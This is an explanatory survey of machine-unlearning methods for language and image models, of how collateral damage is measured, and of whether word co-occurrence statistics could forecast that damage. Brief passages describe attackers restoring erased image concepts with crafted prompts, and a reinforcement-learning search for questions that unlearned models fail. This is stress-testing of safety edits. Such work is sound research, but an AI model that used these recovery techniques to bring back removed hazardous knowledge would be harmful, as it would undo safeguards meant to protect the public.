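# Predicting the collateral damage of AI unlearning from co-occurrence statistics

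## What unlearning is and what the prediction claims

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy regulation. Researchers have since applied it to copyrighted books, the styles of living artists and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The edit usually also harms knowledge the model was meant to keep, and this collateral damage is hard to foresee. It might be predictable from co-occurrence, that is, which words or concepts appear together in the model's training data.

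A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Training uses a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a text. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. A text-to-image diffusion model also has parameters and learns by gradients, but it produces pictures by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps, each guided by the user's prompt.

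*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of unlearning for language models. It divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, which contains everything else. Ideally, the model ends up behaving as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Actually retraining it that way usually takes too much compute. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that the original training of Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the paper's own edit of the model took about one. In practice, the retain set is often a sample of text on which the procedure tries to preserve the model's behavior, because the people doing the unlearning may not have the original training data.

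For image models, the task is looser and is usually called concept erasure. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out that models learn concepts such as nudity or a painter's style from a large and unknown subset of the training images. Their method therefore starts from the concept's name instead of a list of examples to forget.

### How the methods work

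Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the model's parameters to increase the loss on texts in the forget set, on the theory that this roughly undoes the original learning. But the loss has no upper limit, and Zhang and colleagues show that a text keeps changing the parameters about as much as before even when the model can no longer predict it. In their experiments, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. A common remedy is to add a penalty that increases as the edited model's next-token probabilities on each retained passage move away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

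Zhang and colleagues' own fix is negative preference optimization (NPO). Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ), where β is a setting above zero. Its gradient equals the one used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). This multiplier starts at 1, when r is 1, and shrinks towards zero as the model loses the answer. With β at 1, an answer whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value contributes about 2 percent of the gradient it would under gradient ascent. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

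In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. It acts on activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. On forget-set text, RMU pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction and scales them up, so that later layers can extract little information from them. On retained text, it penalises any departure from the original model's activations. RMU changes the parameters of only three layers.

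Eldan and Russinovich's method, WHP, is named after its test case, the Harry Potter novels. They explain that they did not simply reverse the loss because this could remove the wrong knowledge. When Harry introduces himself in the books, a model penalised for predicting "Harry" after "my name is" would unlearn the meaning of "my name is" and keep the plot. They instead looked for the word that a model with no knowledge of the books would predict. To find it, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and lowered the scores of tokens that the copy scored higher than the original did. They also replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy") and recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text. They then fine-tuned the model to give these generic predictions for the real text. Eldan and Russinovich describe the goal as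 forgetting the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", not the name itself. They concede that the model may also forget other writing about the books, such as the Wikipedia article.

Researchers have also tried gradient ascent on image models. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) includes it in a comparison of erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. The more common starting point is Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), named after the open image model Stable Diffusion. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the model and tunes a second copy. At each training step, the frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished image twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the concept's contribution, and ESD trains the second copy to shift its predictions in the opposite direction.

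The damage ESD does depends heavily on which parameters it tunes. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh by tuning only the layers through which the prompt enters, other painters' styles changed little, but tuning the remaining layers also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for removing its target without taking account of related or unrelated concepts, and ESD's loss indeed has no term for retained material.

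Another weakness is that an erased concept often comes back when an attacker finds the right prompt, which may be a string of numbers fed to the model in place of words. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) addresses this in two stages. The first repeatedly erases the concept and searches for prompts that bring it back. The second returns to the original model and erases the concept once, steering the model away from all the collected prompts. The loss in this stage includes a harmless "anchor" concept to protect ordinary images.

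### Why a forecast would be useful

Suppose a developer wants a language model to lose what it knows about biological weapons but keep ordinary virology. Li and colleagues sorted biological knowledge into three levels of hazard: general biology, expert-level virology, and weapons knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox. They tried to remove the middle level, because a weapon-maker would have to learn it first, and to keep as much general biology as they could. Their forget set was research papers on the hazardous topics. They had collected ordinary biology texts for the retain set, but they used general Wikipedia articles instead because their unlearning method, RMU, worked better when the retained text was quite unlike the forgotten text. Nothing in the procedure trained the model to keep introductory virology, and the model lost much of it.

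A forecast made before the run could have changed what the developer protected. A retain set has limited room, and a ranked list of the topics most at risk would show which ones to include. If the developer's method works only with distant text in the retain set, as seemed to be the case with RMU, the list still helps with testing. Nobody can test a model on every topic, and the average score on a broad exam can stay high even when the score on one subject has collapsed. If the forecast showed that vaccines or seasonal flu were at risk, the developer could write questions on them before starting.

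The developer might also refuse a request, or ask for a narrower forget set, if removing some body of virology is predicted to remove most of vaccine science too. For knowledge with both good and bad uses, Li and colleagues also suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists, the original.

Predicting the damage can reduce the work of comparing candidate forget sets, since each set otherwise needs its own unlearning run and each resulting model needs its own round of tests. A single edit of a small model can take little compute, as the Harry Potter case shows, but the work grows with the number of sets. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia text and measured the effect of each one on all 100 topic samples, which makes 10,000 pairs for every combination of model and method. The damage varied considerably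 between forget sets even when the method and its settings stayed the same. *PREUNLEARN* proposes forecasting as an early warning to screen out risky forget sets before full testing.

### The argument from co-occurrence

The case for using co-occurrence as the forecast has two premises.

1. Co-occurrence in the training corpus shapes what a model represents. Things that often appear together come to share internal structure.
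2. Unlearning damage follows shared representation. When a procedure disrupts the structure behind one piece of knowledge, whatever else relies on that structure suffers.

If both hold, co-occurrence should predict damage. In the running example, "smallpox" and "vaccine" often appear in the same documents, while "smallpox" and the culturing of yeast seldom do. The developer should expect an edit aimed at smallpox to hurt knowledge of vaccines more than knowledge of yeast, and could predict this by counting shared documents, without using the model.

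Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, come close to this idea when they discuss why unlearning affects other knowledge. Their main explanation is that models build complex concepts out of simpler ones. Removing a dangerous concept may mean removing its components, which also removes harmless concepts that need them. They add that an unlearning method may also confuse two concepts that "merely co-occur in the data". Damage through a shared component may be unavoidable, because the dangerous knowledge depends on that component, whereas damage through mere co-occurrence looks more like a mistake that a better method or retain set might prevent.

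Both premises describe tendencies, so the conclusion needs its own evidence. Suppose co-occurrence correlates at 0.7 with the overlap between two representations, and overlap correlates at 0.7 with damage. Even with correlations this strong, co-occurrence and damage could be uncorrelated. This could happen if the part of the overlap that comes from co-occurrence were not the part that leads to the damage.

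### How good the prediction would have to be

The claim that co-occurrence predicts damage can mean several things, the weakest being that it predicts damage better than chance. To test this, a researcher would rank the retained topics by how often they appear with the forget set, run the unlearning, and check whether the top-ranked topics were damaged more than expected from a random ranking. A positive result would be scientifically interesting, but it might not help the developer much, because the developer could have guessed without counting that knowledge of vaccines was at more risk than knowledge of yeast.

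A stronger claim is that co-occurrence predicts collateral damage better than frequency alone. Common words appear near almost everything, so "cell" will have a high count with "smallpox" partly because it has a high count with every topic in biology. How often a fact occurs in training may also affect how easily an edit damages it, regardless of what it co-occurs with. A raw co-occurrence count mixes association with frequency, so frequency might explain an apparent success. Measures such as pointwise mutual information, which compares the observed count with the count expected by chance, exist largely to separate the two.

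Embedding distance is the hardest baseline for co-occurrence counts to beat. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the distance between two of them takes moments to compute. Su and colleagues use such distances in their forecasts. Counting co-occurrences takes far more work and requires the training corpus or a good stand-in for it. Eldan and Russinovich, for example, had no access to the training data of the model they edited. A developer who can already measure embedding distance has little reason to count co-occurrences unless the counts add information.

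They could add some where co-occurrence and embedding distance disagree. Smallpox and milkmaids appear together in many documents because both are part of the story of Edward Jenner's vaccine, though they are nothing alike. Smallpox and an obscure poxvirus of insects are close relatives, but few documents mention them together. Co-occurrence would predict damage to knowledge about milkmaids, while embedding distance would more likely predict damage to knowledge about the insect virus.

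## What counts as collateral damage

Researchers need a measure of harm to tell whether unlearning smallpox damages a model's knowledge of milkmaids more than its knowledge of an insect virus. The obvious measure is the change in the model's test scores after the edit. Another, based on the formal definition of unlearning, is the difference between the edited model and a model that never trained on the forget set. A forecast can predict one of these accurately but not the other.

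### The original model or the retrained one

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only the comparison with a retrained model fits the word "unlearning". If the forget set taught the model some wider skill, a model retrained without that data would lack the skill, so faithful unlearning should remove it too. Their example is a model trained without authorisation on mathematical reasoning generated by another model. Unlearning this material should also remove whatever general mathematical ability the model gained from it. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, apply the same standard to side effects, counting a loss outside the forget set as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it.

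Retraining a model without the data on one subject lowers its performance on neighbouring subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without its biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. The second model had a higher loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though its training data still included the articles on those subjects. Its loss was lower on culture, geography and history because both models trained for the same number of steps, and the second spent more of them on those subjects.

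Suppose a model answers 70 percent of a set of vaccine questions correctly. After unlearning smallpox, it answers 50 percent correctly, while a model retrained without the smallpox texts answers 64 percent. Removing those texts from training accounts for 6 of the 20 points lost, so only the other 14 are damage by the retraining standard. If the unlearned model had scored 67 percent, it would have been 3 points below the original and 3 points above the retrained model.

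If many documents mention both smallpox and vaccines, a forget set of smallpox documents will contain much of the text from which a model could learn about vaccines. Co-occurrence should therefore predict the 6 points well. It could correlate with the 20-point drop for that reason alone, and still be useless for predicting the 14 points that the unlearning method added. The 6 points also depend on whether the forget set is made up of whole documents or smaller pieces of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering individual medical tokens out of training data preserved more harmless ability than filtering out whole documents, for the same loss of medical ability.

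Few studies of large models have a retrained reference. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU, a benchmark built on facts about invented authors, includes one, but WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark from Li and colleagues, does not. Where retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that many models on TOFU and an image benchmark were further from the retrained reference after unlearning than before.

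However, developers do not always want the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it may still answer questions about the forget set if the same facts appear elsewhere in the data. A developer worried about smallpox weapons wants those answers gone regardless. A virologist who can no longer get help with vaccines has lost something even if retraining would have had the same effect. For safety work, change from the original model is a reasonable measure of the total damage, and both Rinberg and colleagues and Su and colleagues use it. Working out how much of that damage a better method could have avoided requires comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one.

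### The formulas and what they hide

Rinberg and colleagues define the knowledge-delta for a concept c as

Δ(c) = U(original model, c) − U(edited model, c)

where U is a score, usually the share of multiple-choice questions about c that the model answers correctly. If accuracy on cowpox falls from 80 to 65 percent, the knowledge-delta is 15 points. Their ripple-effect function then takes an average:

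R(x) = the mean of Δ(c′) over all concepts c′ at semantic distance x from the target

Plotting R against x shows how far the damage spreads. The curve averages over concepts at the same distance, so if half of them lose 20 points and half lose nothing, it shows a loss of 10. Embedding distance cannot explain why these concepts differ, but co-occurrence might. The definition allows any measure of distance, so a researcher could replace x with a co-occurrence measure and compare the two curves. Embedding distance also produces some odd neighbours. In Rinberg and colleagues' ranking of Wikipedia articles, the nearest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange is an album of the same name.

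Multiple-choice accuracy also has a floor. With four options, random guessing scores about 25 percent, so accuracy can fall 65 points on a topic that starts at 90 percent but only 10 points on one that starts at 35 percent. Models tend to score higher on common topics, which also have high co-occurrence counts. The counts could therefore appear to predict damage simply because topics with high counts have more accuracy to lose.

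Su and colleagues mainly use perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Their measure of damage is the perplexity ratio:

R(S) = perplexity of text S after unlearning / perplexity of S before

A ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio is sensitive and needs no exam questions, but it does not show which tokens became harder to predict. In a passage of 100 tokens, a ratio of 1.15 could mean that every token became about 13 percent less likely, or that a single token, perhaps the one fact worth keeping, became a million times less likely. Shilov and colleagues therefore also looked at the loss on each token.

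To compare runs that forget to different degrees, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the amount of forgetting. The collateral damage ratio is

ρ = log(PPL after / PPL before) on the evaluation text ÷ log(PPL after / PPL before) on the forget set

where PPL is perplexity. A value near 0 means that the edit was selective, and a value near 1 means that it hurt both texts about equally. Above 1, the evaluation text suffered more than the target did.

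In one of their experiments, gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity by an average factor of 4.97 on the forget sets and 3.49 on neighbouring text from the same subject area. Applied to these averages, the formula gives ρ = log 3.49 / log 4.97 = 1.25 / 1.60, or about 0.78. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material fell by 9.3 points for the forget sets and 3.6 points for the neighbouring text, a ratio of only 0.39, half the value given by perplexity.

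Because ρ is a ratio, it also does not show how large the damage was. If an edit raises perplexity by 10 percent on the forget set and 9 percent on a neighbour, ρ is about 0.90. That is worse than 0.78, although the neighbour has barely changed. Some of Su and colleagues' methods made edits this weak, raising forget-set perplexity by as little as 5 percent on average. A model trained to predict ρ estimates how selective an edit will be, but a developer who wants to know how much vaccine knowledge will survive also needs the numerator, which is the rise in the neighbour's perplexity.

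*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, to compare the edited model's answers with the original model's. A correct answer therefore counts as damage if its wording differs from the original, and a wrong answer counts as preserved if the original model gave it too.

### Lost, suppressed and incoherent answers

None of these scores can distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge the model has stopped expressing. Language models express less than they encode even without unlearning. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared scores computed from three models' internal workings with scores based on their outputs. The internal scores were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, by a relative average of 40 percent.

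One way to test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it is to train the model further. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had unlearned biology through RMU, and it returned to its original level on biology within 50 steps, while the model trained without biology articles needed 325. Most of what RMU had apparently removed was therefore still in the model in some form. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise warns that a model can pass tests of its outputs while recoverable traces remain in its representations. The same test would work for collateral damage. If the edited model regains vaccine knowledge much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, the edit had only suppressed that knowledge.

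Other failures have little to do with facts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made a Llama model unlearn the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and then asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but the model answered C after NPO and repeated the word "Answer" after RMU. Peleg and colleagues argue that the models treated the word as a sign of forbidden material because it had appeared only in the forget set during unlearning.

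A study that scores all these failures as zero groups together effects that may need different predictors. If a word triggers gibberish, the best predictor may be whether the question contains that word. Links between facts in the training corpus would matter more if the edit had destroyed the facts themselves.

### Losses that may be intended

For dual-use knowledge, someone has to decide what unlearning should preserve. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making should lose only the instructions or also the chemistry behind them. This is a policy question, so it can't be answered from the training data. Li and colleagues deliberately targeted expert virology, so a lower virology score was partly intended, though a virologist would count the same drop as damage.

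The line between what to forget and what to retain can be crude in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes the biology texts that accompany WMDP as 24,453 papers to forget and 66,360 papers on general biology to retain. The makers of the retain set left out the papers in the forget set and used keywords to exclude the topics of the hazard questions. A harmless paper that mentions a dangerous virus could therefore end up in neither set. Such papers matter most to a co-occurrence forecast because harmless and hazardous topics appear together in them, but they are also the papers for which it is least clear whether unlearning should preserve the knowledge they contain.

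### The knowledge-holes study

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just et al., 2025, NeurIPS) looks for damage that standard tests miss. It defines a knowledge hole as a well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget set.

The study tested four unlearning methods. It used three to make Mistral 7B forget 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons: gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO with further training on retained text, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. For the fourth, RMU, it used the model that Li and colleagues had released after unlearning hazardous biology.

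Ko and colleagues produced their test questions in two ways. For "adjacent" knowledge, a language model picked keywords from the forget texts and wrote a harmless question about each. A text about a pipe bomb, for example, led to a question about the uses of potassium nitrate in agriculture. This step did not involve the unlearned model. For "latent" knowledge, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. An AI judge gave the highest reward, 10, when a valid question drew a gibberish answer, and varied questions earned a bonus. They kept only questions that earned a 10.

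They then removed invalid questions and questions that the forget texts could help answer. They also removed near-duplicates from the searched set. For RMU, this cut the keyword questions from 1,000 to 105 and the searched questions from 1,627 to 75. So many were removed probably because the forget texts were scientific papers full of ordinary biology. The study did not count losing harmless facts in those papers, even useful ones, as collateral damage.

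Finally, an AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of answers that scored 1 after unlearning, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

| Method | Keyword questions with lowest mark | Searched questions with lowest mark | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
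| NPO with retained text | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 98.7%" is the RMU result on searched questions (74 of 75). The original model averaged 7.7 out of 10 on the same questions.

The losses didn't show up in MMLU partly because its score averages over so many subjects. MMLU is also multiple-choice, and a model may still choose correctly when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even improved for the three methods applied to Mistral, probably because those methods had used its questions as their retain set. MT-Bench, a standard test that grades written answers, did show losses. LLMU lowered the score from 6.7 to 5.1, while RMU lowered it by only 0.3 points.

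The 98.7 percent figure is too high as an estimate of the share of harmless questions that the model fails, because the searched set contains only questions it had already failed. The figure mostly measures how often the model fails those questions again. The keyword questions give a fairer rate, 45.7 percent for RMU, but only for questions built on words from the forget texts.

Another result suggests that the searched figure is a poor measure of the extent of damage. At an early stage of LLMU unlearning, none of the keyword questions received the lowest mark and their average was 7.2, almost the same as before the edit, but the search still found questions on which the model averaged 1.7. Running the same search on the original model would show how many failures it can find without unlearning. The rates also depend on how the edit is done. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with all the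 model's parameters trainable and a lower learning rate, about 60 percent of searched questions and 21 to 24 percent of keyword questions received the lowest mark.

The search proves that serious failures exist where ordinary tests show almost none. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence, from hand-built questions, of similar failures in models that handle images as well as text.

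How well co-occurrence could predict the holes depends on their topics. RMU's holes were mostly about viruses, vaccines and diagnostics, which co-occurrence with hazardous biology would predict. The other methods also failed on cooking, folklore and how to catch a butterfly, and it seems unlikely that any count of documents shared with a forget set about drugs and weapons would have predicted these. Many of the failed answers were incoherent or off topic, so they are weak evidence that the models had lost particular facts. For example, the LLMU model answered a question about losing weight by saying that freedom smells like sugarcane in Cuba, which is not surprising because it had been trained on irrelevant replies.

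Ko and colleagues tried to repair the damage by training the LLMU model on the questions they had found. One version brought back harmful answers to 90 percent of the forget-set prompts. A gentler version brought back 10 percent, but a new search then found more questions, 65.5 percent of which received the lowest mark. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start, but after each of three rounds, the search found new questions the model failed. They conclude that future work should try to predict which harmless knowledge is at risk and protect it before unlearning begins.

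## How co-occurrence and association are measured

To predict damage from co-occurrence, a researcher must first express co-occurrence as a number. Linguists have dozens of formulas for this, and two of the most popular can rank the same word pairs in opposite order. The result also depends on how close two words must be to count as a pair, and on whether the measure allows an association to be stronger in one direction than the other.

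### The formulas

Suppose that "smallpox" occurs in 200 of a million documents, "vaccine" in 5,000, and both in 60.

| | With "vaccine" | Without "vaccine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "smallpox" | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Without "smallpox" | 4,940 | 994,860 | 999,800 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The simplest measure is conditional probability, P(y | x), the share of documents containing x that also contain y. Here P(vaccine | smallpox) is 60/200, or 0.30. This measure doesn't account for how common "vaccine" is. If the two words were unrelated, we would expect them to appear together in 200 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 document. This is the expected count, E, and the 60 documents that contain both words are the observed count, O.

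Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] = log₂ (O / E)

For smallpox and vaccine, PMI is log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. Each extra bit means the words appear together twice as often relative to chance. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed a version of this score as a less expensive substitute for asking thousands of people which words they associate.

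A negative PMI means that two words appear together less often than chance, but this is hard to establish. Two words that occur in 200 documents each would share 0.04 documents by chance, so finding none tells us almost nothing. Church and Hanks made the same point about their newswire corpora, which were too small to show that a rare pair fell below chance. Many researchers therefore use positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero:

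PPMI(x, y) = max(0, PMI(x, y))

The log-likelihood ratio, written G², measures how strong the evidence is that two words are associated at all. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, derived it by comparing two hypotheses. One is that "vaccine" has the same probability of occurring whether or not a document mentions smallpox, which the counts put at 0.005. The other allows two probabilities, 60/200 = 0.30 with smallpox and 4,940/999,800 = 0.0049 without it. G² is twice the natural logarithm of how much more probable the second hypothesis makes the observed counts. For a table of four cells, this works out as

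G² = 2 · Σ O · ln (O / E)

where the sum runs over all four cells, each with its own expected count. The result for smallpox and vaccine is about 394. G² is also high for words that avoid each other, so anyone using it to find associated words has to discard pairs for which O is below E.

Evert (2011), in *Statistical Association and Multiword Expressions*, lists many other scores, including these two:

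t-score = (O − E) / √O

Dice = 2 · O / (f(x) + f(y))

Here f(x) is the number of documents that contain x. For smallpox and vaccine, the t-score is about 7.6 and the Dice score is 0.023.

### Two measures, two rankings

Two very rare words, perhaps a surname and a misspelling, might each occur in two documents and share one of them. The number of shared documents expected by chance is 0.000004.

| Measure | "Smallpox" and "vaccine" | The rare pair |
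|---|---|---|
| PMI | 5.9 bits | 17.9 bits |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 394 | 24 |
| t-score | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Dice | 0.023 | 0.50 |

PMI and Dice rank the rare pair first, while the log-likelihood ratio and the t-score rank smallpox and vaccine first. "Co-occurrence" therefore covers several predictors, and evidence that one fails does not rule out the others.

The measures give different results because PMI does not depend on the amount of evidence. If every count in the smallpox table doubled, PMI would stay at 5.9 bits and G² would double to about 787. PMI is also unstable when counts are small. Deleting the one document that contains both rare words would take their PMI from 17.9 bits to minus infinity, whereas deleting one of the 60 documents that contain both "smallpox" and "vaccine" would lower their PMI by about 0.02 bits.

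The measures disagree in the same way on real text. Evert ranked the words found near "bucket" in the British National Corpus. The top words by PMI were "fourteen-record", "ten-record" and other oddities that occurred only a few times. Log-likelihood put "water" first, "a" second and "spade" third. The t-score favoured common words even more, and its top six included "a", "and", "with", "of" and "the".

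Dunning criticized the chi-squared test, which also overrates rare events. He ranked pairs of adjacent words in about 32,000 words of Swiss financial text. Seventeen of the top 18 pairs by chi-squared occurred only once, including the misspelled "sees posibilities". The top four by log-likelihood were "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". Some researchers still doubted the log-likelihood ratio for very rare events, and Moore compared it with an exact test in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*.

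A simple way to correct PMI is to ignore rare pairs. Church and Hanks dropped every pair that occurred five times or fewer, a cutoff they called arbitrary. Others reduce the scores of rare pairs instead. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) describes multiplying PMI by a correction factor, and *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* (Recchia and Nulty, 2017) gives less weight to co-occurrences involving rare words.

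An obscure but useful fact about a harmless virus may appear in only three documents, all of them in the forget set. A cutoff that drops rare pairs would leave this fact off the list of knowledge that unlearning puts at risk. Without the cutoff, the list would include it, but a developer may have to search for it among surnames and misspellings.

With so many measures available, one can also appear to predict unlearning damage by chance. Evert cites a collection of 57 association measures. If none of them were related to the damage, about three would still be expected to pass a test at the 5 percent significance level, and testing each one with several window sizes would produce more false positives. A researcher should choose the measure before looking at the damage, or check the best-performing one on new forget sets.

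### What to count, and how far apart

The example above counts documents, but linguists often use a window of a few words. Church and Hanks explain that small windows pick out fixed expressions and larger ones pick out broader relations of meaning. They chose five words as a compromise. In their 1988 newswire text, whenever "bread" and "butter" fell within five words of each other, they were exactly two words apart, while the distance between "man" and "woman" varied much more.

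Evert shows the effect of window size with the verb "sell". Among words up to two places to its right, the strongest associates were "share", "goods" and "product", and "soul" came eleventh. When the window was the whole sentence, the strongest were "price", "company" and "market", and "soul" was no longer in the top 21. The associates from the narrow window were mostly things that people sell, while those from the wide window were words about commerce more generally.

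A wide window seems the better choice for predicting unlearning damage, because a language model trains on long passages and can connect words that are paragraphs apart. "Smallpox" and "milkmaids" may appear together in many documents about Jenner's vaccine but seldom within five words of each other. But counting by document treats two words at opposite ends of a long encyclopedia page as a pair, even if they are unrelated. A sensible default is to count co-occurrence within the unit that makes up the forget set, since that is the text the unlearning procedure will use.

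Windows can also produce odd counts when a word repeats. Church and Hanks give a news sentence in which "prohibited" occurs once but "from" follows it twice within the window, so the pair has a higher count than "prohibited" itself. Document counts avoid this problem because each document adds at most one to the count of a word or pair.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as an item. If an item is a string of letters, "doctor" and "doctors" are different items. In Church and Hanks' table, the strongest associate of "doctor" was "honorary", and the strongest associate of "doctors" was "dentists". Reducing words to their dictionary forms would merge the two lists. Counting entities goes further by treating "smallpox" and "variola" as one disease and separating Mercury the planet from mercury the metal. This requires software to identify which entity each mention refers to, and the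 software's mistakes end up in the counts.

For image models, co-occurrence is usually counted in captions. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. They removed function words such as "the", reduced the rest to dictionary forms and kept the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. Captions are an incomplete record of what the pictures show. For example, a photograph captioned "Derby winner, 2009" may show a horse and a jockey without adding to the count for either word.

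Qu and Xie's formula divides the counts by the number of distinct words or word pairs instead of the number of captions. This shifts every PMI value by the same amount, so the ranking is unaffected, but a PMI of zero no longer means that two words co-occur as often as they would by chance. Anyone computing positive PMI from their data would first have to restore the usual divisor.

### Direction

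PMI is symmetric, so smallpox and vaccine score 5.9 bits in either order. Conditional probability depends on which word is given. P(vaccine | smallpox) is 0.30, but P(smallpox | vaccine) is 60/5,000, or 0.012.

The effect of unlearning on related topics depends on which topic is removed. If a developer deletes every document that mentions smallpox and retrains the model, the new model loses 60 of the 5,000 documents that mention vaccines, or 1.2 percent. If the developer deletes every document that mentions vaccines instead, the model loses 60 of the 200 documents that mention smallpox, or 30 percent. The share of B's documents lost when A is removed is P(A | B), so this is the probability to use when forecasting harm to B. It is easy to use P(B | A) by mistake because people more naturally ask what usually comes up with A.

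An unlearning method that edits the existing model may not follow these proportions, but there is no reason to expect its effects to be symmetric either. A forecast based on PMI alone must give the same score to the effect of unlearning smallpox on vaccines as to the reverse. Su and colleagues tested each of 100 forget sets on all 100 topics, so their results can be used to check how often the two effects differ.

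Part of this asymmetry is just frequency. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) defines a log asymmetry ratio for a pair of words:

LAR(a; b) = log [ P(b | a) / P(a | b) ]

When both probabilities come from the same document counts, the shared count cancels and the ratio inside the logarithm is P(b)/P(a). For smallpox and vaccine, the ratio is 0.30/0.012 = 25, because "vaccine" is 25 times as common as "smallpox". A forecast that uses conditional probability therefore also has to outperform one based on frequency alone.

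Church and Hanks' score is asymmetric for a different reason. It counts only cases where x comes before y. In their newswire text, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. This asymmetry reflects habits of word order and is unlikely to matter much for unlearning.

### Association norms

Psychologists measure association with free association tasks, in which a participant sees a cue word and writes down the first related word that comes to mind. The results for many cues are called association norms.

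*The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*, by Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber, describes a collection of word associations that began in 1973. More than 6,000 people gave almost 750,000 responses to 5,019 cue words. Each person wrote one response to each cue they were given, and an average of 149 people responded to each cue. For "book", 43 percent wrote "read" and 5.5 percent wrote "study".

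These percentages show only which responses are stronger than others. Nelson and colleagues warn that the norms probably underestimate weak associations because each person gives only one answer. The norms also depend on who takes part. Students in Florida most often answered "apple" with "red" or "orange" and seldom with "tree" or "pie". The researchers attribute this to the students having grown up among orange trees.

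Small World of Words, a newer online project, covers more than 12,000 English cue words. Volunteers give up to three responses to each cue, which helps reveal weaker associations. The published English data include responses from 100 people per cue.

Human associations are directional, unlike counts of documents that contain both words. The share of people who answer "donkey" to "horse" and the share who answer "horse" to "donkey" are measured with separate cues, so their ratio need not match the ratio of the two words' frequencies.

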